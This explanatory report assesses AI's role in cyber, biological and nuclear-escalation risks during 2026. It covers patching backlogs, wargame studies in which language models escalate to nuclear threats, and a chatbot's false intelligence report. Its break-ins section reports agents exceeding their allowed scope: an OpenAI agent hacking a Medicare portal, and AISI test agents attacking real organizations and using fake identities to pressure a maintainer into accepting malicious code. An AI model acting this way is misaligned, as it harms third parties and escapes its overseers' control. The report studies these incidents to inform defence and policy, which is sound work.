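By December 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into real organizations' computers several times. None of the known break-ins did serious damage, so they show that AI adds small triggers but are weak evidence about whether it adds any large enough to start a catastrophe. In the same year, AI helped defenders find software flaws much faster than they could fix them.

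### Break-ins by AI agents

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent hacked into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was running without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

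The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, deleted anything or kept a way back in. But nobody stopped the agent at the time. OpenAI learned of the breach from a later review of billions of agent runs and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The agency took almost 36 hours to notice the email.

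Some security researchers doubted that this was a hack. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's own code sent visitors to a page that required no password. An email that ABC News later obtained weakens this objection. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia that the agent had made the server carry out instructions and had read parts of its internal files, which goes well beyond reading a public web page.

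A more alarming incident followed in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, during the safety test that Christiano described in Toronto. AISI's *Incident Report* says that researchers gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

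The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. In the terms used earlier, AI supplied the trigger, and careful people kept the probability of escalation low.

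AISI had mistakenly made some of the tasks look impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to look for other routes. This doesn't fully explain what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they could have solved the task as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, so the problem isn't confined to one product.

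These incidents are hard to turn into a trigger rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports three break-ins at outside organizations in about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one per 47,000 records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, or about one in five. The models and tasks differed, and AISI also counted attempts that failed. An analyst could therefore support very different estimates of how often agents misbehave by choosing the test and the definition.

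There have probably been more incidents than we know of. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth break-in, although a much wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious. Victims are even less likely to notice a break-in. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the affected organizations had not detected the activity before Anthropic told them. AI companies can search records of their own agents, but nobody keeps such records for a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home.

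The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own analyses showing that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI to help with their cyber operations. Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the previous year's edition discussed such risks in largely hypothetical terms.

Most intrusions of this size could happen without AI. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that he could not understand the attention to an agent "reading a website" when the FBI appeared to have just suffered a very serious breach. If AI agents had left the Medicare portal alone, human hackers might well have found the same weakness. The accidents are new, however, in that nobody wanted to attack the victims, so the threat of arrest or retaliation that deters people and governments can't prevent them.

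### A model its maker would not release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model and restricted it to selected organizations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said the consequences could be severe once such abilities spread. Its launch partners and more than 40 other organizations could use the model to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

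A company has commercial reasons to describe its product as dangerously powerful, so independent tests matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model outperformed earlier ones, particularly in multi-stage simulated attacks. But AISI could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

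The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed to provide up to $100 million in usage of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked. Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that if everyone had such a model, software makers would have to patch flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

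Because the model was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have produced a similar one by about November, so withholding it could only delay the danger. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated in early June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public that month, with cyber safeguards. The value of the original restriction depends on how defenders used the extra time.

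### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, says that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. A partner bank used the newer model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

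Repairs went more slowly, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security experts checked 1,752 of these flaws and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious. By the date of the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent.

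That percentage partly reflects timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Companies that used a less capable public model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

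After a patch is written, defenders still have to install it on every machine that runs the software, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw that works on one unprotected machine. One of the flaws that Mythos Preview found was in a security library used by billions of devices. Attackers can also learn about a flaw from the patch that repairs it, so researchers usually keep the details private for about 45 days after the patch comes out.

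Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals run a program with the same flaw, and that every two weeks half of those still unpatched install the fix. If attackers need ten weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, 31 hospitals will still be exposed. If AI cuts that time to two weeks, 500 will be. To get back to 31, the hospitals would have to patch five times as fast, halving the number exposed about every three days. AI can help write a patch quickly, but a hospital still has to test it and take equipment out of use to install it.

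Defenders have better prospects in the longer term. A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, and developers can use AI to check new code before releasing it. Anthropic hopes for a "permanent advantage for defenders". This seems plausible for a browser with hundreds of paid engineers, but less so for an old pump controller whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

AI can also prove that some kinds of flaw are absent. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic's account of the project, explains that a computer can check each proof step by step. Such work used to take experts years, and an earlier project on the core of a single operating system took 20 person-years.

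A proof covers only the specified property and conditions. One of the new proofs rules out crashes from memory errors, but only in certain test programs and for inputs up to a set size. Proofs also can't stop people from making mistakes. Anthropic's four break-ins happened because someone had accidentally connected a test to the open internet, and the worst attempt in the AISI incident relied on deceiving a maintainer.

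AI raises the rate of cyber triggers by helping attackers and lowers it by helping defenders fix flaws before they are exploited. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. The patching figures suggest that attackers have the advantage while a backlog of known flaws remains, but that defenders would gain it if they cleared the backlog.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). It tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on practical tasks related to making viruses. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group.

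Those percentages correspond to four and five people. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less successful, to 2.6.

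Even a small gain in the chance of success could matter if a great many people tried, because the expected number of successes is that chance multiplied by the number of attempts. However, completing practice tasks is far from releasing a pathogen that spreads, so the multiplier for the tasks can't be applied to attacks.

The trial also can't show what later models do. It tested models about a year and a half older than those of December 2026. Such trials take months to run and publish, so their results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced. Better models might give clearer instructions and diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, but if manual skill remains the main obstacle, better advice would help novices only a little. Researchers could find out by repeating the trial with current models and more participants. They would also need to study trained biologists,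 who already have the manual skill and might gain more from expert advice.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't evidence that anyone has become more capable of an attack.

### Adapting to capabilities that will spread

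If other companies catch up within a year, keeping a dangerous capability from the public can work only for a while. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that as computing gets cheaper and methods improve, more developers can build a model with any given ability. Controlling all of them becomes harder, and restrictions also block beneficial uses. They therefore want governments to put more effort into *adaptation*, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent.

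They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. For an attack on a power grid, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, better security might block the attack, and backup generators would limit the harm if it succeeded. Their definition holds AI's capabilities fixed, whereas this report's test holds the triggers fixed, so adaptation can lower both factors. Penalties and security reduce the number of successful attacks, while generators reduce the chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe.

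Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, and Project Glasswing combined the two by giving defenders a head start. That was enough time to patch a browser but far too little to replace the control systems of a national power grid, so adaptation works best when it starts before a dangerous model exists. People who fear a superintelligent adversary doubt that adaptation would work against one at all.

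The *International AI Safety Report* takes a similar position in its chapter on resilience. Bengio and colleagues expect that some incidents will happen despite safety measures, so societies also need to absorb shocks and recover from them. Their examples of how to do this include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

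Australia's institutions had trouble with this last task. The prime minister's office heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email arrived. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but that they were not designed to recognize a novel incident of this kind. It also judged OpenAI's disclosure too slow and poorly directed, and recommended that the government consider making such reports compulsory, with deadlines.

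The review concludes that the incident mattered more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government now plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". AISI is also adding tighter internet controls and live monitoring to its tests. Critics of the polycrisis literature expect such reforms, which followed incidents that were sudden, visible and easy to survive. A small trigger can therefore improve adaptive capacity, provided someone discovers it and makes it public.

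### Thirty years of predicted cyber catastrophe

Sceptics point out that similar warnings have been made before. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) responds to an Axios report that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water. The companies reportedly expect one within 6 to 12 months. Lawson traces such exercises back to the 1990s. In a 1996 scenario, the research organization RAND imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later, the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges cyberattacks to be the least effective of Iran's responses so far.

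Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is useful, but objects that companies and officials treat invented scenarios as evidence and that the resulting fear often benefits whoever wrote the scenario. An AI company that warns of a cyber catastrophe may hope to influence the laws that will govern it, or to sell cyber defences.

This record is evidence against claims that a catastrophe is imminent, but it is weaker evidence that the risk is negligible. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 5 percent a year, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of going thirty years without one. The record also comes from a period when few people could mount a sophisticated attack, and many of those who could worked for governments with reasons to hold back. AI could give the same skill to people without those reasons.

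The warnings of 2026 rest on evidence as well as scenarios. Outside experts confirmed about nine in ten of the flaws they checked from Mythos Preview's search of open-source software, and Epoch AI's index draws on tests by several organizations. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed equally good at hacking, without any catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that this comparison relied partly on an early version of Mythos Preview, and on tests too easy to show a difference between the models. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much better at exploiting flaws.

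But to turn a software flaw into a catastrophe, somebody has to want to cause one, reach many essential systems at once and do damage that takes engineers weeks to repair. Nothing that happened in 2026 tested those steps. Even the attack that the companies are rehearsing for would probably kill far fewer than 800 million people, unless the power and water stayed off over a very large area for a long time.

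The companies' forecast runs to October 2027. If no such attack has happened by then, even though models as capable as Mythos Preview have become widely available, the sceptics will have much better evidence than they have now.

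## Whether AI makes an international crisis more likely to escalate

In the spring of 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, an American intelligence analyst reported that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to board the ship. The claim was false, and an AI chatbot had produced it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

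Most cyberattacks only add triggers, but AI advice to the people who decide whether a dispute grows into a war can also change the probability of escalation.

### The Chinese ship

The mistake reached commanders in several steps:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own, according to Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.
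2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other transmissions, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated widely within the military.
4. Commanders took the report to be accurate. They sent up aircraft, and armed personnel got ready to board.
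5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

This account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN. Two of them described the boarding party. One of those two also described the aircraft, as did a third person. Other outlets retold CNN's story without confirming it. A Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports with Ornedo's outlet. The remark that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

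The trigger was the false claim about the cargo. Nobody would have planned to board the ship without that claim, so AI added a potential trigger between two nuclear powers. But human analysts also misread evidence, so chatbots make triggers more frequent only if they increase the total number of such mistakes. One of CNN's sources thought AI mainly adds speed, because it "allows you to get to a bad idea faster".

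The familiar format made the flawed analysis resemble ordinary intelligence (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*), which partly explains why the claim travelled so far. Military organizations also use different AI tools and have no single standard for verifying the results. Mixing sources may have made the error harder to catch. During the Cold War false alarms, officers could compare a screen with separate radars and satellites, but this chatbot had already merged public and secret evidence into one conclusion. Other military systems combine such sources on purpose. For example, the US military's Maven AI system cross-references open and classified information to identify potential targets (Defense One, 2026).

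The late check that stopped the boarding was a form of resilience. If officials trace every claim to its source before any boarding, they will probably catch the next error too, but it may get through if they checked this time only because one of them happened to be suspicious. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before. The officials also had time to check because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes preparation, whereas they would have had only minutes to respond to a missile warning.

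Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that politicians and technology companies worry about rogue AI but have paid little attention to this episode, in which a person supervised the chatbot throughout. He is right that a dangerous trigger doesn't require a system with goals of its own. But a boarding would not have led to war, let alone nuclear war, unless China had responded with force and both governments had then kept escalating.

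### Less time and more to read

Even without a false report, AI could make leaders handle a crisis worse and so make escalation more likely. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current systems could do this by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. In their view, ordinary human error, amplified by machines, may be enough to start such a war even if AI neither launches a weapon nor recommends a strike.

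The US, Chinese and Russian militaries are all building AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems to process information faster, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. Each hopes to benefit from deciding sooner than its opponent. But if one side can decide and strike within minutes, the other has only minutes to respond. Two rivals with the same tools may therefore gain no advantage over each other and have less time to decide than before.

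Weapons can also shorten the time leaders have to decide. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that Russia's hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons reduce the time between detecting a launch and having to respond. Once a long-range missile is in the air, its flight time limits how long leaders have, regardless of how fast their software runs. AI therefore seems more likely to shorten decisions earlier in a crisis, when ships and aircraft confront one another and leaders can still choose how quickly to act.

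Commanders short of time may also choose from a list of options that software has drawn up. The Arms Control Association's article warns that such lists could leave out creative responses. Such omissions are hard to catch, because a commander can reject a bad option on the list but may never think of a good one that is missing.

A faster war also gives people more targets to check. In the first four days of their campaign against Iran, the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets, more than in the first six months of bombing Islamic State, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. That averages one target every 86 seconds. If one person needed two hours to check each target, more than 80 people would have had to be checking targets at all times. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, uses Claude for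 intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

If AI increases the number of intelligence reports but not a team's capacity to check them, the number left unchecked grows proportionally faster than the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can examine 20 reports a day and receives 25, leaving five unexamined. If AI helps analysts write twice as many, the team receives 50 and leaves 30 unexamined, six times as many as before. Most of the extra reports may be accurate and harmless, and so not triggers themselves, but they add vulnerability by making it more likely that a false one gets through.

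### Why people accept a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and to hand over judgements that people should make themselves. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, AI appeals to armed forces because it reduces officers' mental workload, but this also leads to automation bias because officers have less reason to think problems through.

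*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence, from five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to that advice almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for it or it appeared on the screen unrequested. They were correct only about a third as often as people without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled.

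In intelligence work, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer. If an analyst reports that a ship's cargo is unknown, officials will probably ask for more information, but if the analyst confidently reports nuclear components, they may have the ship boarded.

When participants were rewarded for accuracy and penalized for mistakes, they sought and followed the AI's advice less often and answered more accurately, although they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Analysts and generals also have strong reasons to be right, so they might be more careful than the average participant. But they may have less time, and the experiments did not use military staff or real crises. The advice was also always wrong, so the experiments measure how much damage bad advice does but not how often an AI gives it. If a military chatbot is usually right, its users may be more accurate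 overall but still be poor at noticing the rare wrong answer that could start a war.

People also made bad decisions about war long before they had AI. Nuclear strategists have often assumed that leaders weigh costs and benefits rationally, but *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reviews decades of psychological research that casts doubt on this. McDermott (2026) names four biases that affect leaders' decisions, especially in authoritarian states, where fewer people can restrain them:

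- **Overconfidence:** leaders trust their own judgement more than its record justifies.
- **The planning fallacy:** they underestimate how long a plan will take and how much it will cost.
- **The illusion of validity:** they feel sure of a conclusion because the story is coherent, even if the evidence is poor.
- **The prominence effect:** they settle a hard trade-off by whichever consideration is easiest to defend, such as national security.

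A chatbot could plausibly worsen the illusion of validity, since it can turn scattered fragments into a fluent and coherent account, as one apparently did with the Chinese ship. It could also weaken the bias if commanders asked it for every innocent explanation of the evidence. The effect depends a great deal on the questions people ask and the training they receive. The US armed forces had some warning of the problem, because Clark (2025), a former intelligence officer for special operations units, published his commentary *The Dangers of Overreliance* months before the ship episode.

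Leaders can also trust information too little. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports an August 2026 speech in which Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, said that adversaries with simple AI tools were undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. Too little trust in some reports doesn't cancel out too much trust in others, because an officer could believe a false report because it came from a trusted internal system and, on the same day, ignore a true one because it came from outside.

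### Machines reacting to each other

When two rivals use software to decide how to respond to each other, small moves can escalate quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each side answers the other's last move with one that is 20 percent stronger. The sixth response is then about three times as strong as the first move. If each response takes a day, leaders have six days to notice the pattern and call each other, but they have only an hour if each takes ten minutes.

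In this example, speed leaves people less time to interrupt but doesn't make either side more aggressive. Software could also change the size of the responses. If each response were 20 percent weaker than the last, the exchange would die out by itself, and sooner if the responses came faster. The crucial unknown is therefore whether automated systems tend to answer a move with a stronger or a weaker one.

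Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* lists an incident with conventionally armed autonomous weapons as a possible route to nuclear war. It also lists a slower route, in which autonomous weapons change the balance of conventional power and countries that become much weaker might be more tempted to use nuclear weapons.

Some governments might deliberately automate their responses. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier survey experiments suggest that a threat backed by an automated system can seem more credible because people have less control over it and so less opportunity to back down. A more credible threat might deter an attack, which would mean fewer triggers. But if an attack or an accident happened anyway, nobody could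 easily stop the retaliation, so escalation would be more likely.

A third party could also deliberately cause or worsen a war between two nuclear-armed states, which strategists call *catalytic nuclear war*. In most writing on the subject, the third party is a smaller nuclear power, an ally or a terrorist group. Prompted by the AI mishaps of summer 2026, Panda (2026) extends the idea to AI systems that act for themselves in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*. Such a system would supply the trigger, but it would succeed only if the two governments were already suspicious enough to blame each other.

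### Models playing national leaders

Researchers have tried to learn how AI behaves in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. Rivera and colleagues began this work in 2024 with wargames between invented countries. According to a summary of the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

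In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

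On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from total surrender to all-out nuclear attack, and neither could see the other's choice before making its own. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told about the accident, so to its opponent it looked like a deliberate attack.

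Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from nuclear escalation, although all-out strategic attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict accelerated, which casts doubt on the hope that automated threats will deter. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

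Deadlines changed the results. In games without one, Claude won every match against the other models and GPT-5.2 lost every match. In games with a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33 percent and GPT-5.2's rose to 75 percent. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose at the deadline. Each of these percentages comes from only a few games. They are also weak evidence about the effects of hurried thinking, because a deadline in the story gave the models a reason to act soon without reducing the time they had to reason.

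The game's design probably encouraged escalation. In *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic objects that Payne's accidents could only make an action more aggressive, and occurred only after a game had crossed a nuclear threshold. Every game also produced a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. A model that treats a crisis as a game to win has little reason to concede, whereas in 1962 Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both made concessions because each wanted to avoid a war that both would lose.

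Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested models on single decisions instead of long games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences saying, for example, that the country's survival was at stake. They gave each of the 9,514 prompts to eight American and Chinese models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

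In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, another Chinese model, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Random choice would have produced a nuclear answer 40 percent of the time. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 percent of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend not escalating.

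Payne's models therefore look much more dangerous than those of Jensen and colleagues. This may be because escalation builds up over many turns, so a model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike at the start of a crisis may recommend one after a dozen hostile exchanges. That would support the worry about machines reacting to each other. But the two studies used partly different models and very different rules, so Payne's game may have rewarded aggression. Running the same models through both designs would help separate these explanations.

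The models' advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, reordering the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences made three of the models more likely to choose these options. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government that tested a model in only one language and with one wording could badly misjudge what it would recommend in a real crisis.

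### From a model's choice to a leader's decision

A language model is more likely to advise the leader of a nuclear-armed state than to replace one, since no such state has announced plans to let a model lead it. The effect of a model's advice depends on how often the leader follows it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader acting alone would threaten to use nuclear weapons in 2 percent of serious crises, and that the leader's AI adviser recommends a threat in 20 percent. If the leader follows the adviser half the time and otherwise decides alone, threats occur in 11 percent of crises. If the leader follows it one time in twenty, they occur in 2.9 percent. The simulations provide some evidence of how often a model would recommend a threat, but none of how often a leader would follow the advice.

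The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people may follow such advice quite often, but a president, unlike their participants, has many human advisers, some of whom will disagree with it. A leader also chooses what to ask. Because the models' answers vary from one run to the next, an official who already wants to strike could repeat the question until an answer favors striking, and then present that answer as independent support. A determined leader would then be using AI as an excuse, much as the attack on Pleiku was used in 1965.

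Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about the United States and China. Payne reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. This is a reason not to replace experts with models, but it doesn't show whether the experts would have become more aggressive with a model to consult or would have recognized its advice as reckless and ignored it.

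An expert told Politico that some senior US commanders already want to draw on wargame results during a real crisis, according to Futurism. If AI models played those wargames, commanders could mistake any bias the models had towards escalation for accumulated experience.

### Could AI make a crisis safer?

AI might also give leaders more time. In the earlier example based on Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, operators had ten minutes to resolve each alarm, needed two on average, and failed to resolve 0.7 percent in time. If AI-driven warfare cut the time available to five minutes but AI tools cut the average time needed to one, operators would still fail to resolve 0.7 percent. If they still had ten minutes, the same tools would reduce the unresolved share to about 1 in 22,000.

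The strongest argument for using AI in early warning is that it might give leaders more accurate information sooner, especially when a false alarm could lead to war. Software might compare satellite and radar data within seconds, recognize that an apparent launch is sunlight on clouds, or trace a strange missile count to a faulty chip. It might also detect a rival's preparations days earlier, while diplomats could still act.

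However, in the model an alarm is resolved as soon as operators reach an answer, and that answer is always right. In practice, once checking is fast enough, accuracy matters much more than further speed. If an AI tool wrongly confirmed even 1 percent of false alarms as real attacks, those mistakes would greatly outnumber the alarms that operators failed to resolve in time.

Making false alarms rarer also makes each one more believable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a real attack occurs on one day in a million, and that a warning system detects every attack but also raises a serious false alarm on one day in a thousand. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, so an officer has good reason to doubt each one. If AI reduces false alarms to one day in 100,000, about one alarm in eleven is real, and someone in Stanislav Petrov's position has much less reason to doubt the next one.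 Because false alarms are now a hundred times rarer, the danger falls only if the chance that leaders act on each one rises less than a hundredfold. The danger would probably fall in most cases, but by a smaller proportion than the number of false alarms.

Engineers would also find it hard to prove that such a system was reliable. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles. Engineers can train a system on thousands of ordinary days, but they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack and few of tense periods when adversaries move forces and behave strangely. The system's error rate in peacetime may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in a crisis, when a mistake would matter most. A second AI tool could check the first, but the two might fail together if they had learned from the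 same data, as Sagan found backup devices often did.

Governments have also promised to limit AI's role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will keep nuclear decisions for themselves even as militaries adopt AI widely. By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use. Xi Jinping and then-President Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests extending that agreement to every nuclear power.

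These promises make it less likely that a machine will order a launch, but they do little about the information given to the person who can order one. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in that information, and that a review of nuclear systems alone would miss much of the problem. It calls on governments to examine conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence tools as well. Jon Wolfsthal, of the Federation of American Scientists, told Politico that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how to integrate AI even into nuclear command itself.

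The report on the Chinese ship would not have broken any of these promises, because it came from an ordinary intelligence analyst and concerned a boarding. Commanders could guard against a similar error more directly by requiring every report to state which conclusions came from AI and what evidence supports each one. This would take time, and according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, officials' main argument for AI is that it speeds up battlefield decisions. But commanders can probably wait an extra hour before boarding a cargo ship.

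## Whether AI has degraded the information people rely on in a crisis

AI-made fakes drew many millions of views during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 and the 2026 war with Iran, but nobody has shown that any of them changed a government's decision. There is better evidence that fear of fakes leads people to reject real evidence, although many of them had learned to do so from official lies before AI arrived.

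### How bad information makes a crisis worse

False information can mislead officers inside a military command, and it can also affect a crisis less directly when it spreads in public, for instance by inflaming demands for retaliation. Joshua White, a former US official, writes in Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* that wild rumours in the Indian media risked pushing decision-makers to act more assertively.

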